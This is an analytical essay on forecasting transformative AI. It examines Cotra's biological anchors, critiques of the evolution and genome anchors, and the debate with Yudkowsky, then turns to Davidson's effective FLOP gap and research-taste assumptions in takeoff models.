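Cotra combined six hypotheses and assigned a 10% probability to all of them being far too low. The evolution and genome hypotheses start from biological quantities other than brain computation, although the genome hypothesis also uses the brain's speed.

| Hypothesis | Median requirement, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (1 to 10^3 seconds) | 10^32 | 20% |
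| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (10^3 to 10^6 seconds) | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (10^6 to 10^9 seconds) | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| All of the above far too low | None | 10% |

The weights are from Astral Codex Ten. Epoch AI's guide swaps the figures for short and long horizons, but the three neural-network hypotheses total 65% in both sources. Together with the lifetime and genome hypotheses, which also use the human brain's computing speed, they total 80%. If the weights are added in order, starting with the hypothesis that requires the least compute, the total passes 50% in the medium-horizon row.

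Cotra called the weighting the "most subjective and fraught part of the exercise." She began with equal weights, then marked down the lifetime hypothesis because machine learning models had always taken longer than people to learn a task. Some people told her that a model with the right curriculum would eventually learn more efficiently by its own methods, but she wasn't persuaded. She also marked down any path that would already be cheap, because somebody would probably have trained a transformative model if it had cost a million dollars. At $30 billion, she was indifferent. Equal weights gave a similar median date but quite different probabilities for the next five or ten years, the period Open Philanthropy cared about most.

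A commenter on Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) interpreted the 10% reserve as the chance that 2020 methods would fail with any amount of compute. The obstacle might be a missing design that no brute-force search would find, or a lack of suitable training data and environments. The commenter guessed that about half of the reserve was for data. Cotra had warned in the announcement of her report, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), that many input parameters "aren't pinned down well."

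Although the medians are this far apart, four of the six hypotheses surprisingly give dates within twenty years of 2050. Astral Codex Ten wondered whether this was a sign of truth or of numbers adjusted to reach a respectable answer. Much of the agreement follows from the assumed growth rates. Cotra assumed that algorithms and chip prices would each improve twofold about every 2.5 years, and that spending would double every two years after 2025. Together, these increase the affordable computation by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, it takes only 16 or 17 years to cover the 6.5 orders of magnitude spanned by the four lowest medians. The agreement on dates is therefore weak evidence that any of these hypotheses is right.

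### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum Less Wrong and has written about AI since the 1990s, thinks the whole method is mistaken. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy differently. Yudkowsky argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because people know less about how they use it.

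On this view, a forecaster needs to know how fast knowledge about building minds will grow and how much compute AI requires at each level of knowledge, but there is no usable graph of either. Moravec's careful work on the retina was therefore wasted, and averaging several biological estimates with wide ranges would not make them useful.

Yudkowsky also thinks Cotra's answer is too high. Neurons typically fire at most about 200 times per second, so the brain has to do a huge number of things in parallel. A fast chip can imitate parallel steps by doing them one after another, but slow parallel hardware cannot in general do sequential steps all at once. He also argues that by 2040 researchers would be using some method that needs less compute and that nobody had yet thought of, rather than training a brain-sized network with a more efficient version of 2020 methods.

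Cotra's model assumes that better algorithms halve the compute requirement every two or three years. Yudkowsky replied that, at this rate, algorithms would have improved only about fiftyfold between 2006 and 2021. Researchers could then have reproduced any 2021 AI using 2006 techniques and about fifty times the compute it originally took, which he found absurd.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, provided data from chess. Modern algorithms would have won the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less compute than the winner used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost far more, by well over a thousandfold. But 1995 algorithms cannot reach 2015 performance on any realistic amount of hardware. The chess record supports Cotra on tasks that old methods could already do and Yudkowsky on new ones, which would include transformative AI.

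Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, answered the argument about watts by listing the conditions that would make power consumption informative. AI would have to improve steadily as it used more power, approach the brain's consumption just as it began to succeed at things like vision and speech, and show insect-like abilities at insect-like power levels, and there would have to be no better measure. He thought computation met such conditions. He also expected human scientists to come closer to the brain's efficiency in software than in hardware.

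His other main reply, which he also makes in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, was that the report is more useful for bounding the date than for pinpointing it. Once developers can afford one route to transformative AI, somebody may take that route or a cheaper one. Cotra had written that her estimates could be too conservative for this reason, but she treated them as central because other considerations pointed the other way. Yudkowsky answered that a bound holds only if the expensive route works at all, and he suspected that scaled-up GPT models would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Events have favoured Cotra on that point, and Astral Codex Ten wrote in 2026 that her report had "nailed the scaling hypothesis."

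A commenter on Karnofsky's reply argued that evolution and human researchers search for intelligence along different paths, so anyone who uses one path to predict the other must first show that they are connected. Another commenter responded that the paths are connected because researchers know about brains and partly copy them. This seems right for neural networks, but it doesn't show that the two paths require similar amounts of computation.

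Scott Alexander concluded in 2022 that the report deserved an update of more than "literally zero." Two arguments had persuaded him. Christiano had compared natural and human designs and found that the natural ones are usually better by a finite margin, often a few orders of magnitude. The margins in his table spanned five orders of magnitude, though, and some change quickly as technology improves. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, had argued that new methods tend to appear once researchers have enough compute to experiment with them. Alexander also saw that the analogy could fail, much as a Victorian who noticed that the moon travels through space might have predicted that spaceships would arrive once ships were as large as the moon.

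### No information, a wider range or a lower estimate

Yudkowsky's strongest claim is that the brain figure carries no information. But anyone who would raise their estimate of what AI needs if neuroscientists discovered that the brain performs 10^25 FLOP per second is treating the brain as evidence. Yudkowsky himself uses the brain to set an upper limit, since he is confident that a mind as capable as a human's could run on fewer operations per second than the brain usefully performs. However, that limit applies to what a sufficiently skilled builder could do, and doesn't cap how much computation the first builders will need for training.

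A milder version of the objection is that nobody knows how to convert brain computation into AI computation, so the range should be wider. This would seriously undermine a single figure like Moravec's, but it matters less for Cotra, whose distribution for the requirement already spans about 22 orders of magnitude. If that is four standard deviations, one standard deviation is 5.5 orders. Adding an independent conversion error with a standard deviation of three orders, or a factor of a thousand, gives √(5.5² + 3²), or about 6.3 orders. The distribution becomes only about a seventh wider.

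The case for a lower estimate is better, but much of the reduction belongs in another part of the model. Cotra defined the requirement in terms of 2020 algorithms and accounted for later discoveries through the rate of algorithmic progress. If the requirement halves every 2.5 years, it falls about 4,000-fold in thirty years. Lowering the 2020 figure to allow for the same discoveries would count them twice. If Yudkowsky is right about new methods, the rate should be higher, but he gives no number for it. It is also unclear from history whether the estimate should be lower or higher, since deep learning turned out to need more compute than Moravec had imagined.

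Part of the reduction does belong in the 2020 requirement. Carlsmith's speed of 10^15 is probably enough, but the minimum needed may be much lower. In a Less Wrong comment that Alexander quotes, Vanessa Kosoy argued that if biology uses a poor algorithm, AI will match it with less compute than biology needs. So the neural-network medians make more sense as soft upper limits than as central estimates. Treating them that way would move probability towards lower requirements, and the 10% reserve would still cover the possibility that the method doesn't work.

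Any such correction also applies to Davidson's median of 10^35 FLOP and *GATE*'s default of 10^36.5, since both come from Cotra. If the brain's speed is 10^14 instead of 10^15, the medium-horizon median falls from 3 × 10^34 to between 3 × 10^32 and 3 × 10^33. In Davidson's simplest calculation, with growth of half an order of magnitude a year, a similar cut in the requirement would bring full automation forward by two to four years. But both models take the requirement as an input instead of calculating it from brain speed, so their forecasts would stay the same until somebody entered a new number.

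## Evolution and the genome as estimates of what AI needs

For the evolution anchor, Cotra added up the computation performed by every nervous system since the first neurons. For the genome anchor, she based the AI's size on the amount of information in human DNA. She gave each anchor a weight of only 10%, but forecasters have used the evolution figure as an upper limit on how much computation AI could need.

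### Counting the computation in evolution

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, multiplied three numbers:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals alive at any time × 10^4 FLOP per second per animal = 10^41 FLOP

The time is counted from when animals split from other organisms with complex cells, about 600 million years ago. That is closer to 2 × 10^16 seconds, but a factor of two hardly matters here. The other two numbers are based on nematodes, tiny worms of which 10^20 to 10^22 are alive today. One well-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, so Cotra assigned each worm 10^4 FLOP per second and treated the worm as the average ancestor.

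Together the worms perform 10^25 FLOP per second. Today's 7 billion people come close, with 7 × 10^24, but before agriculture there were fewer than 10 million people, and they performed about a thousandth as much as the worms.

Without the worms, the total depends on which animals remain. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate that there are 10^19 living insects. If each had a fruit fly's brain, together they would have 10^24 neurons. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP per second, and more abstract models take 1 to 10.

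| Animals counted | FLOP per second | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Nematodes (Cotra) | 10^25 | 10^41 |
| Insects, with abstract neurons | 10^24 to 10^25 | 10^40 to 10^41 |
| Insects, with simple neurons | 10^27 | 10^43 |
| Human line since the split from chimpanzees | 10^22 | 2 × 10^36 |

Removing only the worms changes the total little, because insects then account for most of it. Counting only the human line lowers the total by almost five orders of magnitude, to less than Cotra's median for long-horizon neural networks. This estimate, in the last row, covers 6 million years and is generous, since every ancestor is counted as having a modern brain.

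The level of detail in the neuron model matters even more. The most detailed models that Shulman and Bostrom considered need up to about 10^10 FLOP per second per neuron. They estimated that simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take a computer with 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second, or up to 3 × 10^51 FLOP in total, though their own inputs give 10^34 for the lower end, not 10^31. Cotra's figure is near the bottom of this range because she allowed only about one operation per second per synapse.

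Cotra gave the result a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude, with a wider spread below the median than above it. She thought engineers could improve on evolution by using smaller populations and cleaner tests of fitness, which would justify a lower median. But her estimate also left out the forerunners of neurons and the chemistry of early animals' DNA, so she kept the median unchanged to compensate, which she called an "easy fudge". Lowering it would also have put the evolution anchor below the long-horizon networks, which seemed odd for a hypothesis about inefficient search. The median of 10^41 therefore relies on a guess that the computation she left out roughly offsets the gains engineers could make.

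### The genome anchor

Evolution searched through compact genomes that grow into brains, rather than through all possible brains, and researchers might be able to do something similar. Each base pair in DNA can take one of four values, so four pairs fill a byte, and the human genome contains about 750 megabytes of information. Cotra set the number of parameters equal to the number of bytes, 7.5 × 10^8, which is roughly a millionth of the number in her neural-network hypotheses.

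The rest of the formula, including the model speed of 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, is the same as for the neural networks. For the horizon, Cotra used the length of a human generation, because selection acts on a genome only through whether its owner survives and reproduces. She allowed 1 to 32 years, with a midpoint of about 5.5 years, or 1.7 × 10^8 seconds. Her median of 3 × 10^33 FLOP then implies about 2 billion data points, each as long as a childhood:

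10^16 × 1.7 × 10^8 × 2 × 10^9 ≈ 3 × 10^33 FLOP

Cotra doubted that researchers could soon build such a network. It would perform more than ten million operations per parameter each second, while ordinary networks perform 1 to 100 each time they process an input. If a compact design were easy to find, researchers would already be using it to save money. Even with the right design, the usual training methods might not find good values for the parameters.

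Cotra also tested the hypothesis on mice, whose genome is about as large as the human one. If the hypothesis were correct, about $2.25 million should have been enough to train a network with that many parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second to pick up new video games quickly. Researchers had tried to build systems that learn complex skills quickly, but none had succeeded by 2020. She considered this substantial evidence against the anchor.

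Genome size also can't explain why people do science and mice don't, since both genomes have the same number of bytes. The formula distinguishes the two species only by brain speed and horizon. Cotra preferred a looser interpretation, in which the genome indicates how much of an ordinary network's training must use long horizons, but she saw no strong reason to choose it over other ways of estimating that share.

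### Would the same search work again?

The evolution anchor assumes that an artificial search using as much computation as evolution did would also produce human-level intelligence. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) note in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* that critics often confuse the computation evolution used with the computation people would need to repeat it using modern software.

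Jennifer Lin, whose review they summarise, argued that a search also needs a suitable set of designs to search through. Brains have complicated feedback connections, and their structure changes during life. Nobody knows how to specify a set of designs that includes everything evolution could try. If the set contains no design capable of general intelligence, more computation won't help.

On the other hand, natural selection was a wasteful way to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of the selection went into contests between parasites and immune systems, and that lethal mutations kept recurring. In dangerous environments, animals often died before they could benefit from what they learned. An engineer could avoid much of this waste, but they could not say whether the saving would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

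AI systems provide some evidence that the saving is large. AlphaStar took about 10^23 FLOP to train, which is less than evolution used in one second by Cotra's count. If AI research were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals. By the same count, Grok 4's training run used as much compute as 50 seconds of evolution. This evidence is a good reason not to use 10^41 FLOP as a best guess.

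### The cost of simulating an environment

Animals evolved in a world that already existed, but a programmer rerunning evolution would have to simulate one. In *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, the forecaster Sempere (2022) objected that Cotra had left out the computation this would take. Alex Guzey, whom Sempere quotes, added that nobody can work out how an animal's neurons would fire without also computing what happens around it.

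The size of the omission depends on how detailed the environment must be. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running the hardware for the video game Minecraft for a billion years would add 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and that a computer used to simulate the atmosphere would add 4 × 10^29. Both are negligible next to 10^41. But the blogger Meandering Moose proposed simulating every atom and arrived at 10^60 FLOP, even assuming an implausibly low 1 FLOP per atom per second.

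A moderately detailed world could fit within Cotra's budget. Suppose simulating the environment takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP per second, less than half of what the neurons take. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^14 square metres, so each 10-by-10-metre square would get almost 10^12 FLOP per second, roughly the power of a good graphics card. That might be enough for detailed physics. But if every nematode needed its own surroundings simulated at 10^11 FLOP per second, the total would rise to 10^48 FLOP.

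Shulman and Bostrom also doubt that the best environment would look much like nature. Programmers already develop AI in games and theorem-proving systems, and an artificial world designed to reward abstract reasoning might produce intelligence faster than a realistic one.

This is a good argument about how to build AI, but it weakens the evolution anchor. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to specify the simplest world in which human-level intelligence could evolve. They gave up partly because the result would have depended only on speculation about what conditions could have been enough, and no longer on what evolution had actually required. Human-level intelligence is known to have evolved only in the full environment, so a forecaster who substitutes one that takes less compute to simulate needs separate evidence that it would work.

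The researcher Ege Erdil tried to avoid the problem by using energy to estimate an upper limit on the computation evolution could have performed. The Earth receives about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. Erdil combined this with the least energy physics allows for erasing a bit, then reduced the figure greatly to account for warmth, inefficiency and energy that evolution didn't use. The result was 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

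Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical limit with the efficiency of the human brain and lowered the ceiling to 6 × 10^40 FLOP. That looks too low. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP per second on 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule, and at that rate a billion years of the Earth's energy would allow 2 × 10^47 FLOP. They must have used much lower values for usable energy or brain speed. They also concede that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself, so an energy limit doesn't determine how much compute it would take to simulate the environment.

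### The selection problem

Even a perfect copy of evolution on Earth might fail if the original was a lucky accident. Shulman and Bostrom compare the possibility that human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life to the possibility that it evolves on only one in 10^1000. Either way, the inhabitants of any planet where it evolved would find that evolution had produced them, so our own existence doesn't obviously show that evolving intelligence is easy.

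Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Suppose a fair coin toss determines whether ten people exist (heads) or a thousand (tails), each in a numbered room, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were randomly chosen from the people who exist. All of them are in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% are after tails, so heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence is evidence for possibilities with more observers. That makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you learn your room number, so the two effects cancel and heads and tails end up equally likely.

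Applying the Self-Indication Assumption to evolution nearly eliminates the selection problem. A universe where intelligence is common contains far more observers like us, so under the assumption it becomes 10^1000 times more probable relative to one where intelligence is rare. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. Even under this assumption, intelligence could evolve some orders of magnitude less often than once per solar system.

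Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, with evolved intelligent beings as the group to sample from, our existence is not evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. The evidence has to come from facts that our existence didn't require, such as the separate evolution of memory and tool use in octopuses. Their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants also developed impressive abilities outside the human line.

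Shulman's slides give three ways to interpret the evidence from these animals. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from a flatworm-like ancestor. There may be a hard step between the intelligence of crows or chimpanzees and that of people. Or the ancestor may have had an unusually extensible type of brain, which later species inherited. Evidence from octopuses and crows can't rule out the last possibility, because their nervous systems have the same ancient origin as ours.

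The timing of evolution provides more evidence about how much luck intelligence required. A step is "hard" if it would normally take longer than a planet remains habitable. On planets where intelligence evolves anyway, the hard steps tend to be spread evenly over the available time, and the time left at the end is about as long as the gap between two steps. Earth has perhaps 1.1 billion habitable years left. The economist Robin Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps, only 21% of the planets that produce intelligence would have done so this early. Hundreds of hard steps are therefore very unlikely, and there was probably at most one in the 6 million years since our split from chimpanzees.

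But the timing limits the number of hard steps, not how hard each one was. Hanson compares evolution to a burglar who must pick several locks within an hour. If we hear only about successful burglars, we can't tell a lock that normally takes a million years to pick from one that takes ten hours.

### Best guess or upper bound

Karnofsky contrasts the biological anchors report with climate models, which try to include every major factor and produce a best guess. The report leaves out factors that will almost certainly matter, such as the difficulty of finding suitable training data. He doubts that anyone will build transformative AI through one enormous run of trial and error, and uses the report to judge when it would become surprising if transformative AI still didn't exist. The report projects that by 2100 developers could afford as much computation as all animals in history performed.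 They would also have had 80 years to find a cheaper method. Karnofsky therefore put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about two in three, and could sympathise with anything from one in three to 90%.

10^41 is more convincing as an upper bound than as a best guess, because if engineers can do better than evolution, the bound is just higher than necessary. The argument can fail only if the figure is too low, for example because the environment takes a lot of compute to simulate or because intelligence evolved through a rare accident. Cotra reserves 10% probability for this possibility. She thought one could defend 25% but couldn't see a case for 50%.

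The selection problem need not raise the ceiling as much as the rarity of civilisations suggests. Hanson's median scenario has one expanding civilisation for every 10^20 planets, but a simulated world has no dying sun, so a programmer can run one world for longer instead of simulating 10^20 Earths. With n hard steps, the chance of completing them all grows roughly as the n-th power of the time available, as long as that chance is small. Making up for odds of one in 10^20 therefore takes a run about 10^(20/n) times as long, which is 2,000 times with six hard steps, Hanson's estimate, and 5 million times with three, the bottom of his range. Erdil likewise concluded that the correction is probably no more than six orders of magnitude, which would raise the ceiling to 10^47. Erdil argued that no correction is needed if everything relevant to general intelligence evolved in the past 10 million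 years.

If the odds were one in 10^1000, evolution would need a run 10^167 times as long under the same formula with six hard steps, and the ceiling would be useless. We can't rule this out from the evolutionary record, but progress in AI is evidence against it. Humans would exist whether or not neural networks could recognise objects or control movement, so the selection effect doesn't apply to those successes. Engineers achieved them with a tiny fraction of 10^41 FLOP, so these abilities, at least, didn't depend on extraordinary luck. Some ability that AI lacks could still involve a hard step. Hard steps before the first neurons, such as the origin of complex cells, matter less because engineers don't need to repeat them.

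The ceiling therefore survives a moderate selection effect, although 10^47 FLOP is safer than 10^41. An environment that takes a lot of compute to simulate could push it higher. The correction also matters for Karnofsky's date. Cotra's mouse calculation implies about 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020. According to Epoch AI, she expected this to improve by six orders of magnitude before levelling off, and capped spending at 1% of the largest economy's output. If that cap were $1 trillion by 2100, a training run could use 10^35 FLOP. Better algorithms would have to supply the remaining six orders of magnitude to reach 10^41, or twelve to reach 10^47. Nobody has shown that the compute needed to simulate a world would fall at the rate Cotra assumed for algorithms.

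## Human ability spread and game-playing history as estimates of the gap to full automation

Modellers use brains and evolution to estimate one number, the compute needed to train an AI that can do everything. A takeoff model needs at least one more number to represent AI speeding up its own development before full automation. With only the requirement for full automation, AI in the model would contribute nothing to research until it could do all of it. Davidson therefore added a requirement for AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, and interpolated between the two.

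In *Takeoff speeds report*, the document behind the Full Takeoff Model, Davidson weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. AI counts as able to do a task if adapting the workplace to it would be profitable and take less than a year. The effective FLOP gap is the ratio of the effective FLOP required for AI to do all tasks to that required for 20% of them. Davidson's best guess for this gap is 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, but Davidson would not be surprised by one or eight orders of magnitude.

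If AI doesn't help with research, the length of takeoff in years is the gap in orders of magnitude divided by the orders of magnitude that effective compute grows each year. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a gap of 10 takes one year to cross, a gap of 10^4 takes four and a gap of 10^8 takes eight. Under Cotra's projected growth, which starts at 0.36 orders of magnitude a year, a gap of 10^4 takes 11 years. Davidson considers the gap second only to the full requirement among inputs that are both very important and very uncertain.

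### Limits on the gap

In 2022 the largest training run, for Google's language model PaLM, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Davidson's median requirement for full automation was 10^36 FLOP. He started from Cotra's 10^35 and added one order of magnitude because doing every task is harder than transforming the economy. The gap could therefore be at most about 11.5 orders of magnitude.

PaLM was also far from doing 20% of the world's cognitive work. Davidson supposed that AI at that time could have added at most $500 billion a year to the world economy, or about 1% of what people earn. The value of AI was doubling every two years by rough market estimates, and training runs grew about tenfold over the same period. Going from 1% to 20% takes a little over four doublings, so on this trend AI would reach 20% above 3 × 10^28 FLOP. That leaves a gap of at most 7.5 orders of magnitude to full automation.

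The upper end of this calculation, the compute needed for full automation, comes from Cotra's biological estimates. Davidson's best guess for the gap falls to two or three orders of magnitude if full automation needs only 10^30 FLOP, and rises to five or six if it needs 10^38 or more.

### How much tasks differ in difficulty for AI

A wide gap would make sense if some jobs are much easier for AI than others. To estimate the difference, Davidson used an extrapolation by the researcher Lukas Finnveden of how GPT models would score on a set of language tests as training compute grew. The models would reach 90% on the easiest test with four to five orders of magnitude less compute than on the hardest. One of the tests closely resembled the models' own training, and leaving it out reduced the gap to about four orders. Davidson subtracted one more order because newer training methods get more from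 each increase in compute. But researchers tend to pick tests that are about equally challenging for current models, while real jobs vary much more, so Davidson then added two orders. Three of the resulting five orders come from data on AI and two from judgement.

A second comparison is between AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft, and the language model GPT-1. They are similar in size, with 139 million and 117 million parameters, but AlphaStar took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP to train and GPT-1 took 10^19. AlphaStar learned partly by playing long games against versions of itself, which gives much noisier feedback than predicting the next word. If some jobs require this kind of training and others require only text prediction, models of the same size could differ by four orders of magnitude in training compute. This difference might add to the one between language tests, so Davidson finds a gap of eight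 orders of magnitude plausible.

The concept of horizon length, from the biological anchors report, supports the same conclusion. If AI could learn the easiest 20% of tasks from one-second episodes but needed year-long episodes for the rest, the gap would be at least 7.5 orders of magnitude. Davidson thought episodes of ten seconds and one month were more realistic, which gives a little over five orders of magnitude, but he put less weight on this argument because it isn't clear that horizon length is a useful concept.

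### Crossing the human range in Go and in language

Davidson also asked how much more training compute an AI needs to go from weak to excellent at a single task. The best Go players are about 2,800 points above an intermediate amateur on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. Doubling the training compute of DeepMind's AlphaGo programs raised their ratings by about 300 to 700 points, so crossing that range takes four to nine doublings, or one to three orders of magnitude. But an intermediate amateur can't make a living at Go. Starting just below professional level halves the range, which AI would cross with 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude more compute.

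The language estimate is less exact. GPT-3 used about 2.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-2. Davidson's rough sense was that AI able to do 20% of language tasks would need about two more improvements as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to do all of them. That would take five orders of magnitude more effective compute, or four with better training methods.

Davidson trusted the Go figure more because it involves a comparison with people, but the best guess from this evidence is five orders of magnitude, higher than either estimate. Both estimates cover narrow areas, and crossing the human range in every kind of paid work should take more than crossing it in one game. This correction is sensible, but it leaves Go with little influence on the final number, since Davidson could just as easily have ended up at five if Go had taken three doublings or twelve.

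### Brain size in animals and people

Humans have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzees, and Davidson allowed another factor of three for better "software". Together these make roughly a tenfold improvement, which is enough to cross the gap if chimpanzees could do less than 20% of human tasks even after evolution had prepared them for office work. How much training compute this takes depends on how much more data a larger model needs. Under DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla scaling law, data grows in proportion to model size, so training compute grows with the square of model size and the gap is two orders of magnitude. If training compute is instead proportional to the computation a brain performs while growing up, the gap is about one order of magnitude, since chimpanzees and people learn for similar lengths of time.

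Rats have brains about 100 times smaller than ours. If a suitably evolved rat could do 20% of cognitive tasks, the same reasoning gives a gap of four to six orders of magnitude. Davidson found the chimpanzee a more plausible starting point. Nobody has observed either animal doing paid cognitive work, so the choice between a gap of one order and a gap of six depends on a guess about which tasks an animal could have evolved to do.

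For differences among people, Davidson looked at studies of brain volume and IQ and concluded that a 10% larger brain might add about 4.5 points. A tenfold increase consists of about 24 steps of 10%, so it would add:

24 × 4.5 ≈ 110 IQ points

That is the distance from an IQ of 45 to one of 155, which Davidson thought would cover the range from under 20% of tasks to nearly all of them. Under the Chinchilla law, a tenfold larger model also needs ten times the data, and therefore 100 times the training compute, so the gap is two orders of magnitude. With a narrower IQ range and no extra data, the gap falls to half an order of magnitude. Healthy adult brains differ in size by much less than a factor of ten, so most of the calculation extrapolates beyond the range that the studies covered.

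All the brain comparisons treat ability as a single scale. As Davidson points out, a person with an IQ of 45 can't multiply seven-digit numbers mentally, yet calculators have done so for decades. AI may likewise automate a fifth of today's work with methods that bring it no closer to automating the rest. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post about the report's main lessons, Davidson compares this to farming and says machines may have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700 without coming close to general intelligence.

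### From the evidence to 10,000

| Evidence | Gap, orders of magnitude | Davidson's weight, 1 to 5 | Source system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon length | More than 5 | 2 | Cotra's training hypotheses |
| Differences between tasks | About 5, possibly 8 | 4 | Language models, AlphaStar |
| Progress within a task | About 5 | 3 | Go programs, GPT-2 and GPT-3 |
| Brain size across species | About 3, possibly 1 | 2 | Chimpanzees and rats |
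| Brain size among people | 2 to 3, possibly 0.5 | 3 | Brain volume and IQ |

Davidson doesn't describe a formula for combining these. A weighted average of the five, using 5 for horizon length and 2.5 for human brains, is 4.2, close to the best guess of 4. Leaving out the two rows on brains raises the average to 5. With no feedback, the brain evidence therefore shortens takeoff by a little under ten months at tenfold growth a year, and by about a year and eight months at half an order of magnitude a year.

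One further argument, which has a weight of 4 but no numerical estimate, is that companies may find it hard to automate part of a job. Suppose there are 100 small tasks, each job uses 90 of them, and AI is no use in a job until it can do 80 of the 90. If AI learns the tasks in random order, it will have learned almost 90 of the 100 before it can help with a typical job, and full automation follows soon afterwards. Businesses usually reorganise their work to avoid this problem, but that tends to take decades, and in Davidson's model even a large gap closes in less than twenty years.

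In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an unnamed reviewer borrows Moravec's image of cognitive work as a landscape being flooded by a rising tide of AI ability. The area of each region represents how much people earn from a kind of work, and its height represents how hard that work is for AI. The effective FLOP gap is the difference in height between the low ground and the highest peak. How fast a program improves at Go is weak evidence of the size of that difference. AI has already passed the best humans in some areas and hardly started in others, so the reviewer would drop most of the evidence from within single tasks.

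The reviewer accepted the brain comparisons only as lower bounds. Jobs differ both in how much intelligence they demand of people and in how hard they are for machines relative to people, and brain size bears only on the first. When several lower bounds disagree, the right response is to use the highest, because averaging them lets the weakest evidence pull the answer down. This seems correct, and it would raise the best guess from four orders of magnitude to at least five. It would not produce a precise forecast, because a lower bound is still consistent with a gap of eight.

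The reviewer also questioned the assumption that larger brains receive more training data. It has some support across species. Cats learn at about two weeks that a hidden object still exists, and humans learn this at about eight months. By the reviewer's figures, humans have 65 times as many neurons in the cortex as cats and take roughly 17 times as long. But there is no sign that people with larger brains have longer childhoods, so the IQ calculation should give one order of magnitude instead of two.

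### What the model does with the gap

The full simulation's median takeoff of 3 years is much shorter than the 8 years from simple division, mainly because spending rises and AI starts to do AI research. Davidson estimates that AI that can do 20% of tasks in the whole economy can do 20% to 40% of the tasks in AI research, and speeds up that research by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. This speedup grows as automation continues, and the feedback shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

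Conditional on full automation by 2100, Davidson's personal probabilities are 25% for a takeoff of under a year, 50% for under three years and 80% for under ten, which is close to the simulation's results. These probabilities depend heavily on the compute requirement. With a median requirement of 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36, they rise to 40% for under a year and 70% for under three years.

Widening the gap in the model oddly lowers the compute needed for easy tasks, because the code uses the gap to set the whole automation curve, including the part below 20%. With Davidson's best guesses, AI needs 10^32 FLOP to do 20% of tasks and about 10^30.6 to do 5%. Suppose a user raises the requirement for the hardest tasks from 10^36 FLOP to 10^39 but has no reason to change the figure for 20%. The gap is then 10^7, and the code lowers the requirement for 5% to 10^29.5, a twelfth of what it was, although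 the user has learned nothing new about easy tasks. Investors in the model start spending much more when AI can do 6% of tasks, so the increase in spending starts about two and a half years sooner.

This is a side effect of stretching one curve to fit two numbers. If the code sets the early requirements as fractions of the 20% level, the same update does not change the date of the investment surge. With the full requirement fixed, a smaller gap delays full automation, because AI becomes useful later and so helps less with the research. This result also looks like an error but is intended. Davidson presents it as a general lesson about takeoff and timelines, but it holds only if nothing else changes with the gap. If the gap is large because AI fits badly into existing workplaces, AI might also contribute less to research, and full automation could come later.

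### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model describes research taste by analogy with human ability. It multiplies taste by the number of experiments an AI company can run, so doubling taste has the same effect as doubling the number of experiments.

The modellers assume that research taste is lognormally distributed among human researchers, so each standard deviation above the median multiplies taste by the same factor. In the original version, researchers at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations up, had 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, which implies a factor of about 1.5 per standard deviation. An AI's position on this scale rises in proportion to the logarithm of its effective compute. The modellers estimate the rate of this rise from how fast AIs crossed the human range on other measures. In Davidson's evidence, AI crosses the range of professional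 Go with about one order of magnitude more compute but might need four in language, so the estimate depends heavily on which measures they choose.

These two borrowed numbers largely determine whether progress accelerates without more computers. Software efficiency S grows at a rate proportional to research effort divided by S^β, where β again describes how much harder each improvement is to find. If each doubling of effective compute brings m doublings of taste, research effort grows as S^m, and

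growth rate of S ∝ S^(m − β)

When m is larger than β, each doubling of software takes less time than the last, which the modellers call a taste-only singularity. This happened in 38% of simulations with Lifland's December 2025 parameters.

Kwa, who later built the two-equation model, questioned whether the human scale extends that far. If taste multiplies by 3.7 every three standard deviations (Kwa rounds 3.1 to three), an AI nine standard deviations above the median would have 3.7^(9/3), or about 50, times the median researcher's taste. If taste instead rises linearly, by 2.7 every three standard deviations, the figure would be 1 + 3 × 2.7, or about 9. Human data can't show which is right, because only about one person in 10^19 is nine standard deviations above the median in a normal distribution, and no such person has ever lived.

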